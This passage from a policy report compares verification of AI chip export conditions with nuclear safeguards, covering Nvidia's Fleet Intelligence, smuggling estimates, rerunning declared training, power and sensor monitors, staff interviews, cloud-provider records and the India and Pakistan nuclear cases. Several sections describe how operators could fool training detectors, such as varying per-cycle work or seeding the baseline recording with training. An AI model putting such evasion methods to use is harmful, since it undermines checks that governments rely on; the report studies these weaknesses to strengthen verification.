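The largest working system of this kind is Fleet Intelligence, a free tool from Nvidia, which sells the chips, for customers to monitor their own equipment. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026.

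The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. As Nvidia describes it, the agent collects data on power use, temperature, utilisation, memory, connections between chips and hardware errors, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects. A dashboard shows the customer's chips by site, with alerts for faults and low use.

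The service also checks the integrity of chips, daily or on demand. Each chip measures its own configuration and signs the result, and an Nvidia server compares it with the values for genuine firmware and returns a pass or fail. These checks work on Nvidia's two most recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not check its integrity, so data from H100s reaches Nvidia without the cryptographic proof that newer chips provide.

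In Nvidia's technical description, the service groups machines by the location the customer gave when enrolling them. The description does not explain how the service would determine that location independently. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which relays a Reuters report, describes an optional feature that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, which would be a form of timing check.

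Nvidia extended the tool's use in two steps during November 2026. Early in the month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

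On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They would use the tool to show BIS the identity and location of their chips during its audits, and Nvidia would continue to check customers' sites in person. The announcement did not mention American neoclouds, the largest general cloud companies or firms that buy chips for their own use.

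Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how it would verify location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company disclosed no penalties for neoclouds that don't comply, though Nvidia can presumably refuse to sell them more chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia who said he would install the tool "by all means" if it helped get his customers approved.

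Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. The company did not say how many GPUs the new requirement would cover, so the figure does not show what share of the neocloud trade is under observation. The figure is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Nvidia runs in its own cloud service.

In nuclear terms, Fleet Intelligence combines the operator's accounts with some of the instruments that inspectors use, but the seller runs the instruments. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows the difficulty of relying on the seller's count. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion, which it denied. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the autumn of 2026 that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. The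 Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that in December he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked. He added that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips and was still investigating. Both of his accounts may be right, but outsiders have no independent count to compare with Nvidia's.

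### The dispute over feasibility

Members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which chip companies have opposed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that he said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. He acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, argues that a software update would be enough, because timing would only extend attestation features that Nvidia already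 sells and cloud companies already use.

The H100 demonstrations and Nvidia's own tool make it hard to argue that the basic timing technique is infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, since nobody appears to have published a trial across a large fleet whose owner had a reason to defeat it, which is when an export condition matters most.

Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with Chinese ties. The second point is correct, and more timely location data would not resolve it. But a supplier still has to locate a chip before it can learn who uses it, and a chip in an undeclared country violates the export condition whatever it is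 computing.

### Estimates of smuggling

How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how many chips are diverted. For some time Nvidia maintained that none were. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang told senators at the December 2026 hearing he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

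Researchers have estimated the amount of chip smuggling in three ways, with enormously different results. The first is to add up known cases. Feldgoise counts more than ten schemes that prosecutors or journalists have exposed. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, cited prosecutors' allegations of $160 million in exports and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips and $510 million in diverted servers. If the allegations hold up in court, such a sum is an approximate minimum, because it leaves out undetected schemes.

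C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used trade and procurement records to map routes through Chinese universities, South-East Asian countries and shell companies. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS found 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and $13.4 million of restricted chips that moved through South-East Asia between 2022 and 2025. These totals are also low, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. It linked a further $4.6 billion in purchases to Megaspeed, a company under investigation, but this does not show that any of the goods reached China.

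Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have built statistical models that use known smuggling cases to estimate the total, including undetected cases. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI attributes about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, to smuggled chips. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced cost about $30,000 each. At that price, 450,000 chips would cost over $13 billion, about a thousand times the value of the shipments that C4ADS found in the South-East Asian records.

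Most of that gap comes from assumptions about how much smuggling remains hidden. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 200,000 if they had found half of the trade and a million if they had found a tenth. Nobody has measured the hidden share, which Feldgoise compares to the underwater part of an iceberg. The models are probably closer to the truth than the case counts, which are bound to be too low, but the models cannot support a precise figure.

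The known cases are more informative about where chips disappear. A chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Huang told senators that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". Inspecting only the buyer's declared data centre would start too late to catch diversion along the way. A registry would have to start at the factory, and each seller would have to report the serial numbers and the next holder, much as India and the United States jointly notified the IAEA of each shipment to Tarapur. Someone would then be accountable for every chip, including those still in a warehouse, where timing checks cannot locate them.

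## Checking what the chips are used for, on site and through a cloud provider

Even if a chip passes every location check, its owner may be using it to train a model they promised not to train. Inspectors can detect misuse of a reactor more easily because it leaves physical traces.

A power reactor operator who wants plutonium for weapons would prefer to unload some fuel after a few months instead of the usual several years, because long exposure builds up plutonium isotopes that weapon designers would rather avoid. Unloading early sends more fuel than usual through the plant, and inspectors can estimate from an assembly's radiation how long it spent in the core. If the operator later removes plutonium from storage, the accounts no longer match what inspectors measure. This evidence lasts for years, so an inspector who visits every few months can still find it.

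Inspectors can't tell by examining a chip whether it spent two months on forbidden training or on weather forecasts, because the next job overwrites its memory and the trained model may already be elsewhere. They therefore have to observe the work as it happens, or make the operator commit at the time to a record that they can test later.

### Three promises and the evidence for them

The difficulty of inspection depends on what the buyer has promised. The undertaking in INFCIRC/66 rules out any military purpose. Training a model on hospital scans takes almost the same computation as training one to find airfields in satellite pictures, so inspectors would have to look for evidence of a breach in the training data, the identity of whoever ordered the work and the later use of the model.

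A seller could make the promise more precise by naming the military bodies and types of data it excludes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that states could write military limits as limits on data, such as weapons data. They add that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military applications. Their methods are meant for thousands of chips working for months, and would probably miss a targeting model trained on fifty chips over a weekend.

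A promise not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computing is easier to check because it concerns a quantity. If the limit is 10^26 operations, 1,000 H100s at full rated speed would need a little over three years to reach it. During that time, an inspector who had counted the chips and confirmed they were not connected to others would have little else to check. But 20,000 H100s could reach the limit in about two months, so inspectors would have to know how much of the chips' time went to training and whether several runs had built on the same model.

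The seller could also require safety tests before large runs. Because this is a promise to do something, the buyer can produce the evidence itself, but inspectors would have to confirm that the results came from the right model. That model does not exist before the run begins, so the tests would have to cover a smaller predecessor or versions saved at fixed points in the run. Baker and colleagues propose testing at regular intervals of training computation or benchmark performance. An operator could also avoid the tests by not declaring the run, and inspectors can rule this out only if they can detect large undeclared runs.

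In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think agreements to share AI chips are workable now if the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. A seller that today required buyers to make promises about how they would use the chips would be accepting a good deal of that risk.

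### Re-running part of the declared work

If the buyer owns the chips, it also controls the building, the software and the staff, so every record comes from the party that inspectors are checking. One remedy is to rerun some of the computations.

The operator logs each training job and keeps its code, its data and copies of the model's weights from regular points in the run. When it saves each file, it gives the inspectors a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. The hash reveals practically nothing about the file but would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Later the inspectors pick random intervals between saved copies of the weights and repeat the computation from the copy at the start of each interval to the one at the end. The result should closely match the saved copy, though rounding differences between machines can prevent an exact match.

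Checking random intervals in a log catches an operator who invents innocent work to account for the chips' time. If a quarter of the intervals described work that never took place, eleven random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. If only 1 per cent were false, inspectors would need about 300 checks for similar confidence, as they would when looking for missing chips.

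An operator could forge an interval that passes the test without doing the work. Baker and colleagues describe further tests against such forgeries, but they say that detecting code and data built to fool the check is still an open problem. An operator could also do the declared work in twenty days and claim that it took thirty. Repeating the computation would confirm the result but not reveal the ten spare days, so inspectors also need a good estimate of how fast the work should have run. Baker and colleagues also list making that estimate as an unsolved problem.

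Repeating the buyer's work exposes more secrets than the other methods, because the model, the data and the code all have to enter a machine the inspectors trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a small separate cluster, where the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers while the buyer guards the surrounding room and controls what leaves it. Repeating 1 per cent of the work of 20,000 chips would take about 200 similar chips. The secrecy rules in INFCIRC/66 restrict what inspectors may pass on, but this arrangement would keep them from learning the secrets at all.

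Harack and colleagues discuss leaving the comparison entirely to software that both sides have examined. Human inspectors can judge odd results better, but they would remember what they saw. H100s and newer chips offer confidential computing, which isolates data from whoever runs the machine. This could protect both the buyer's model and the inspectors' test questions, as long as neither side can tamper with the hardware.

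### Reports that the chip signs

A chip that can sign a statement about its identity could also sign one about the computations it has run, for example that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. According to Baker and colleagues, a limited version of this already exists as open-source software.

Existing certificates support honest declarations, but an operator who wants to hide a run can avoid requesting a certificate or delete it afterwards. To close this gap, Baker and colleagues outline a scheme based on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. That software would record every job, and the operator could not switch the recording off. Nobody has yet shown that such a scheme works against a determined owner.

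*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers reports on the amount of computing used and on which chips are connected. The connections matter for a training limit because a very large run normally needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. Encrypted links between chips could confirm the size of a cluster and prevent the owner from connecting more chips than agreed.

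The main weakness is that the owner has physical possession of the chip for years. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a security module in Intel hardware in 2020. Manufacturers can often fix faulty software remotely, but not flaws in the silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding a new feature also requires a new generation of chips, which Harack and colleagues expect to take at least a few years.

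Baker and colleagues worry that inspectors may distrust the maker of the chips, for instance if American inspectors had to rely on a Chinese design. An export condition reduces that worry when the supplier state's own companies design the chips, but it gives the buyer more reason to worry, because a foreign chip that signs reports for a foreign government might reveal more than the buyer agreed to. A certificate can consist of hashes and totals, which seem to reveal little, but the buyer would probably want proof that nothing else leaves the chip. Giving that proof would mean showing parts of the design that chip companies guard closely.

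### Monitors outside the chip

Inspectors can avoid relying on the chip by attaching a separate device to it. Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times, so the electric current the chips draw follows a repeating pattern.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of work. He fitted a statistical model only to the work that a hypothetical operator had declared, which was answering users' requests and standing idle. The monitor raised an alarm when the current differed from the model's pattern, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests,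 usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The test used one chip and a small model of 168 million parameters, and the imagined operator did not adapt its disguise to the detector. Another weakness is that the operator produces the recording of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold from 340 five-second windows. When he added 18 windows of training, about 90 seconds, the monitor stopped detecting a training run that shared the chip with ordinary requests, and it gave no sign of failure. Inspectors would not have found the fault by running some training openly, because the monitor still flagged that kind of training. They would have to supervise the recording itself.

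Metering the power of a whole building would be much cheaper than putting a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which this method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises worked, which was to vary the amount of work done in each training cycle to an extreme degree. It hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of measurements still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. No one has yet confirmed these figures in a real building.

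Electrical readings reveal little about a model's data, but they can reveal its structure. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A buyer might therefore insist that a sealed device analyse the readings on site and send out only alarms.

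*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of monitor, installed on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would hash all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator would keep the original data and hand over any part the inspectors later requested. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random requests would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. An optical splitter would let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive.

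The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop an operator from sending out the results of hidden work, so it would not stop a run whose results stayed inside. It also would not stop an employee from carrying a model out on a disk. Someone would have to prevent that separately, and the gap is serious when the owner is a government. Taps between the chips would show more, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions require redesigned networking hardware.

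### Interviews with staff

Interviews need no new hardware, and large AI projects involve so many people that it is hard for them all to tell the same false story. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who built or maintained the data centres. An engineer could say which runs took priority, who asked for them and where the finished models went. None of the electrical methods can provide this information, so interviews are one of the few sources of evidence about military use.

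The inspection rights at Tarapur included access to relevant people, which is a precedent for interviewing staff. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to an agreed list so that staff do not reveal unrelated secrets. They also propose channels for whistleblowers, with regular private meetings that make it harder for an employer to silence them.

No one knows how often interviews would uncover a violation. A government can give the forbidden work to a small, vetted group that it keeps under watch, and it can prosecute anyone who talks. Fewer people may also know about a run as AI systems take over more engineering. In a state that treats its AI work as a military secret, inspectors may find it harder to get frank interviews than electrical readings.

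### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider owns the machines and controls the software that the customer's programs run on, so it can collect evidence without asking the customer to build anything. Providers already gather much of the necessary data for billing, improving their service and detecting fraud, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| What the provider holds | What it can show | What it leaves open |
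|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, owners and payments | Whether a known restricted party is renting | Who is behind a front company |
| Chip type and hours rented | The most computing the customer can have used there | What it rented elsewhere |
| Number of linked chips and traffic between them | Whether the job could be one large run | Which model or data the job uses |
| Power use and activity of each chip | Whether the work looks like training | What the model is for |
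| Amount of data leaving | Whether a file as large as the model could have left | Who receives it and makes copies |

Cloud providers generally promise not to read their customers' data, and confidential computing can prevent them from doing so. These protections make renting more attractive to a cautious customer, but they also remove the provider's best chance of seeing what a model is learning.

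Know-your-customer checks, which banks developed against money laundering, address the first row of the table. Avellar and Grunewald list what a chip exporter should collect in a high-risk case, including the customer's registration details, owners and executives, the intended use, and a statement that the use is not military. The exporter then screens the names against government lists. A cloud provider can do the same with its customers.

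A cloud provider can also compare the stated use with the customer's business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips should have to explain why it needs them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would justify the order.

They rate audits of the computing a provider has supplied higher, at medium. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds in use and the share of peak speed achieved. A customer that rented 2,000 H100s for 90 days and achieved half their rated speed would have used about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the limit of 10^26. But thirteen such rentals would pass the limit, and each might be in a different name at a different provider. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends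 assuming that one actor may be coordinating many apparently unrelated customers. These customers could work in parallel, or one after another, with each continuing to train the model the previous one had saved.

Providers would have to compare records to find such a group, and Avellar and Grunewald point to the way banks share signs of fraud. A supplier state would need to include providers from other countries, since a customer could otherwise rent the last part of its computing from one outside the scheme. The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers, but it does not create a shared record of each customer's total use.

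#### Distinguishing training from other work

Providers can also read the chips' built-in sensors. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. At its false alarm rate, a provider would have to look into about 31 of every 1,000 jobs that were not training.

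The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. For each of the twenty kinds of disguise, they tested a version of the classifier that had seen no examples of it. The detection rate fell below 90 per cent for five kinds, and for the hardest it was between 43 and 87 per cent. A provider could therefore use the readings to decide which customers to question, but should not treat normal readings as proof that a customer is following the rules.

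The same sensor readings are much more useful in a rented data centre than in one the buyer owns, because a tenant controls its own programs but not the software that reads the sensors. An owner controls both and could feed false numbers to an outside inspector. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would work against an owner only if the hardware prevented tampering with the sensors and their reports.

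### Leased reactor fuel and rented chips

A provider can end a rental in seconds by closing the customer's account, and no government has to agree to return the chips. The customer immediately loses the use of every rented chip, whereas a reactor can usually run until its next refuelling after its fuel supplier stops deliveries.

The nearest nuclear counterpart is an arrangement in which the supplier takes the fuel back after use. Russia and Iran signed such an agreement for the Bushehr power reactor in February 2005. Russia would supply the fuel, and Iran would return it after it had been used and cooled, so the plutonium in it would also leave the country. Iran belongs to the NPT and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so IAEA inspectors monitor the fuel until it leaves. That takes years, because spent fuel has to cool before anyone can transport it safely.

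Renting out chips reverses the Bushehr arrangement, in which the recipient keeps the reactor and returns the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. A cloud customer gives up the chips when the contract ends but may keep the model. If the supplier is mainly worried about the trained model, as it would be with a military system, an ordinary rental may leave the customer with what the supplier most wants to control.

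A rental contract could resemble the Bushehr arrangement more closely if it kept the customer's model weights on the provider's machines. The customer could send questions to the model and receive answers, but could not download it. When the contract ended, the provider would delete the model or keep it in secure storage, and could confirm from its own records that no file of that size had left. Customers would dislike this, because they would have paid for a model they could use only with the provider's permission. To spare smaller customers, a supplier could apply the condition only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation.

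### A foreign operator on the recipient's soil

Some governments want the data centre on their own territory even if a foreign company runs it. The company then keeps the technical advantages of a cloud provider, because it controls the software, reads the sensors, checks its customers and can shut down accounts from its headquarters.

The host government controls almost everything else. Its police can enter the building, its courts can forbid the company to report to anyone abroad, and many of the staff are probably its citizens. If it seized the chips, the supplier would face all the problems of checking chips that the buyer owns. Chips that needed a new licence from abroad every few weeks would stop working within weeks of a seizure, unless the state found a way around the licence. Encryption keys held in another country could protect the customers' models.

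In nuclear practice, the host state is responsible for safeguards even when a foreign company runs the plant. Under a 2010 agreement between Russia and Turkey, a subsidiary of the Russian state company Rosatom owns the Akkuyu plant in Turkey and is responsible for operating it. Turkey still answers for safeguards because the plant is on its territory. A chip agreement could likewise have the host state promise to let the operator send its reports, to admit inspectors when the reports raise questions, and not to seize the equipment.

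Such a promise would help even if the host later broke it, because the supplier would notice within hours that the data centre had stopped reporting and could halt further deliveries while the host was still learning to run the machines alone. When the buyer owns the chips, routine reports may all still look normal after a change of use.

A local operator can also provide reports. Avellar and Grunewald mention that the Emirati company G42 is developing a system to make computing use more transparent within Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. But a company that depends on its own government for permits, contracts and electricity is less free to report that government's misconduct than a foreign firm that can leave.

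### When the government is the customer

Know-your-customer checks are designed for bad customers that hide their identity. If the host's science ministry rents the chips, the provider knows who the customer is but learns almost nothing about what the chips are used for. If the ministry later gave its model to the air force, no sale or change of ownership would alert the provider, because both belong to the same state.

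A government can also demand terms that a private customer could not. It may classify the work, admit only staff with a security clearance or require an isolated section of the data centre with no outside connection. Each demand can be reasonable for a tax office or a health service, but together they stop the provider from taking readings and from ending access remotely. If the building is on the government's territory, the provider also needs its customer's permission to stay.

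Renting from a data centre abroad is safer for the supplier, partly because a government is unlikely to put its most sensitive military work on foreign machines. This reluctance keeps the supplied chips out of that work, but the supplier learns nothing from it about what the government does on its own chips.

Nuclear inspectors are used to government operators such as the state bodies that run India's inspected power reactors. The IAEA does not need to investigate who the operators are, because it can measure the fuel. Among conditions on chips, a limit on training computation could be checked in the most similar way. The government could run its work on a separate group of rented chips and let an outside inspector read their power use and hours. It would not have to reveal which ministry ordered the work, so the arrangement might be acceptable even for classified projects. To check a ban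 on military use, the supplier would have to rely mostly on the government's word and on what its own intelligence services could find out.

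## What happened in India, Pakistan and Israel

India and Israel each obtained a reactor from abroad on little more than a promise of peaceful use, and each imported other items that were subject to inspection. Pakistan accepted inspections of every reactor it imported, but built its enrichment plant from parts it bought piecemeal. The three cases allow a rough comparison of the inspected imports with everything else.

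### India's CIRUS reactor and the 1974 test

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor as foreign aid, and the United States sold India about 20 tonnes of heavy water to run it. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and gave the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. The IAEA did not open until the following year, and neither supplier arranged regular inspections of the reactor.

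The reactor, later called CIRUS, started up at Trombay near Mumbai in July 1960. It burned natural uranium, and India learned to make the fuel itself, so Canada could not control the reactor by withholding fuel. Reactors of this type make a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. Running at full power for 250 days a year, CIRUS would have made about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, slightly more than the IAEA's figure for the amount needed to make a first bomb. In the mid-1960s India opened a plant at Trombay to separate plutonium from the spent fuel.

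Both suppliers warned India in advance. In November 1970 the American government told India that a nuclear explosion, even one India called peaceful, would be incompatible with the terms of American help. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, sent a similar warning in October 1971. India did not accept this interpretation. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and described the test as a peaceful experiment.

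Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in May 1976, but India kept the CIRUS reactor. India ran it, with a long break for repairs, until the end of 2010, when it closed the reactor under a later deal with the United States.

IAEA inspectors could not have prevented India's nuclear test, but they would have counted the fuel as it left the reactor. India would have had to divert it in front of them or send them away, and either step would have alerted other governments before the explosion. Without inspections, India and its suppliers were left arguing about the meaning of "peaceful" after the plutonium had been used. A supplier that sells AI chips on an end-use statement it has no right to check is in roughly the position Canada accepted in 1956.

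### Tarapur and Rajasthan after the suppliers withdrew

India's 1974 test led the United States to pass an act in 1978 that required most buyers of American reactor fuel to put all their nuclear plants under safeguards. India refused. The United States sent its last fuel for Tarapur after a close Senate vote in September 1980. India complained that the United States had broken its 1963 promise to supply the station for thirty years, and some in India argued that the breach released the country from its own promises.

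The two governments settled the dispute in 1982 by agreeing that France would supply the fuel and the IAEA would go on inspecting. China and Russia later sold fuel for the station too, also under safeguards. India had an opportunity to end inspections when its supplier stopped delivering, but it kept them because it needed enriched uranium. It could not make enough itself, and every seller willing to provide it wanted inspections.

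The Rajasthan power station depended less on foreign fuel because its reactors burned natural uranium. In December 1963, Canada agreed to help build the first of its two heavy-water units, each of about 200 megawatts, and later agreed to help with the second. The IAEA's annual report for 2023 dates the safeguards agreement among the agency, Canada and India to 30 September 1971. When Canada withdrew after the test, the first unit was running and the second was unfinished. Indian engineers completed the second unit, which entered commercial service in 1981.

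Inspections at Rajasthan continued without Canada, because the duty to admit inspectors did not depend on further Canadian deliveries. The Soviet Union then sold India heavy water on condition of safeguards, and India signed another agreement with the IAEA in November 1977. The 1971 agreement kept Canada's inspection condition in force until March 2015, almost 39 years after Canada's cooperation ended. India's newer agreement with the IAEA then took over the same items.

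Canada's knowledge was harder to keep under inspection than its equipment. India based a series of its own reactors on the Rajasthan design, and the first, near Madras, started up in 1983. The IAEA had no right to inspect these reactors because India had built them without safeguarded parts or fuel. India also built Dhruva, a 100-megawatt research reactor at Trombay that started up in 1985 and became its main source of plutonium for weapons.

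### The 2009 agreement and India's separation plan

For three decades after the test, India could buy little nuclear fuel or equipment abroad. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to change this. Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, lists what India agreed to do in return for cooperation in *Challenges and Opportunities for Extending NPT-Related Commitments to the Non-NPT States*. India would separate its civil and military programmes, place the civil plants under IAEA safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, work towards a treaty to stop the production of weapon material, and strengthen its export controls.

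India published its separation plan in 2006. It offered to open to inspection 14 of the 22 power reactors it then had running or under construction, which would raise the inspected share of capacity from 19 to 65 per cent by 2014. In September 2014, Carlson counted 14 of 20 existing reactors. The reactors India kept back included those near Madras, four at Kaiga on the west coast and two newer ones at Tarapur. It also kept back its fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume.

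India's plan left a plant off the civil list if it was inside a larger complex of military importance, even if the plant itself did no military work. India therefore did not have to admit inspectors to sensitive sites such as Trombay. India also reserved the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civil.

The resulting safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/754, entered into force on 11 May 2009, after the main exporting countries had exempted India from their rule against supplying states without comprehensive safeguards. India added plants to the agreement's list in stages. By mid-2016 the IAEA had suspended the five older agreements, including the one for Tarapur, and moved the items they covered to the 2009 agreement.

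Carlson finds this arrangement better than the one it replaced but still unclear. The IAEA inspects every plant on India's list, while it spends only about 5 per cent of its safeguards effort on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. But Carlson notes that important stocks of material and plants that India calls civil remain outside the list, and that India officially describes some plants as serving both civil and military purposes. He is particularly concerned about a plan to make weapon-grade plutonium in fast breeder reactors for "civil" use, which India says it needs as fuel for future thorium reactors.

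India therefore has three categories of nuclear facilities and material: inspected civil, uninspected civil, and military. No outsider monitors transfers between the last two, so India can move material from one to the other without telling anyone. For example, it can use uranium from an uninspected civil stock in a military reactor.

The boundary around India's inspected facilities is firmer, but some movement across it is possible. A listed reactor can leave inspection only when India and the IAEA agree that it is no longer usable for nuclear work. The rules for reprocessing are looser. Under its 2006 separation plan, India offered its Tarapur reprocessing plant for inspection in "campaign" mode, which means inspectors leave when the plant switches to other fuel. The plant's staff, equipment and experience can therefore serve both the civilian and military programmes in turn. The substitution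 rules also make the two programmes less separate than the plan's name suggests, although they do not let India reduce the inspected stock.

India could use its additional protocol to make its nuclear activities clearer. Such protocols normally give inspectors more information and wider access, but India has accepted only a small part of the standard text. According to Carlson, its protocol requires it to report nuclear exports it makes to states without nuclear weapons. He also regards the 2007 US-India cooperation agreement as a lost opportunity because it did not make the major promises of 2005, including the test moratorium, binding.

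An exporter that wanted chip buyers to separate civil from military computing would face the same choice of method. If the buyer chooses which data centres count as civil, it can leave out any site where it does not want inspectors. A data centre is also easier to split between civil and military use than a reactor, because its operator can reassign a rack from one ministry to another in an afternoon.

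### Pakistan's inspected reactors

Pakistan's first reactor was a small American research reactor. The IAEA supplied it as an agency project, and its safeguards agreement dates from March 1962. Canada then provided the country's first nuclear power station, a 137-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Karachi. Pakistan, Canada and the IAEA concluded a safeguards agreement for it in October 1969, and the reactor started up in 1971.

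After India's test, Canada asked its customers for stricter terms, including safeguards on all their nuclear plants. Pakistan refused because India had not accepted such terms. In December 1976 Canada stopped sending fuel, heavy water and spare parts. Pakistan kept the reactor going with its own engineers and in 1980 began loading fuel it had made itself. It continued to admit IAEA inspectors under the 1969 agreement.

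Canada's departure still weakened the inspections. The Karachi reactor takes on fresh fuel while running, a few bundles at a time, so inspectors could not wait for a yearly shutdown to count the bundles in the core. While every bundle came from Canada, they could compare deliveries with what they found in the reactor and the storage pond. Once Pakistan was making bundles in a plant outside safeguards, inspectors no longer knew how many existed. An operator could in principle have run extra bundles through the reactor briefly and removed them for their plutonium without leaving a gap in the accounts.

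In the early 1980s the IAEA told its Board that it could not adequately verify the reactor with the equipment it had there. It did not report that Pakistan had diverted anything. After some resistance, Pakistan agreed to more cameras and other monitoring equipment, and the agency was able to resume normal verification.

A supply cut-off could similarly weaken inspection of AI chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, sends its data to a service that Nvidia runs. A supplier that cut off a customer completely, software included, could lose the ability to monitor chips it had already delivered. The operator might also fill the gaps in its racks with chips from elsewhere. A chip agreement should therefore make it a separate duty of both sides to keep the monitoring service running after sales stop.

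### Pakistan's enrichment plant and the return of foreign suppliers

Pakistan also agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The safeguards agreement for it took effect on 18 March 1976 and also covered plants that Pakistan might build with French know-how. In 1978, under American pressure, France abandoned the sale before delivering the most important equipment. The IAEA still lists the agreement as in force, so the IAEA keeps its rights under it even though France never completed the plant.

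By then Pakistan had another route to a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and had obtained Urenco's centrifuge designs. From 1976 he led a project to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. His buyers ordered pumps, valves, electrical equipment and special metals from firms in Europe and elsewhere. Because these firms sold parts and not a whole plant, no exporting government thought to demand inspection of the finished plant. In April 1979 the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan over Kahuta, but the work continued, and by the mid-1980s the plant could produce highly enriched uranium.

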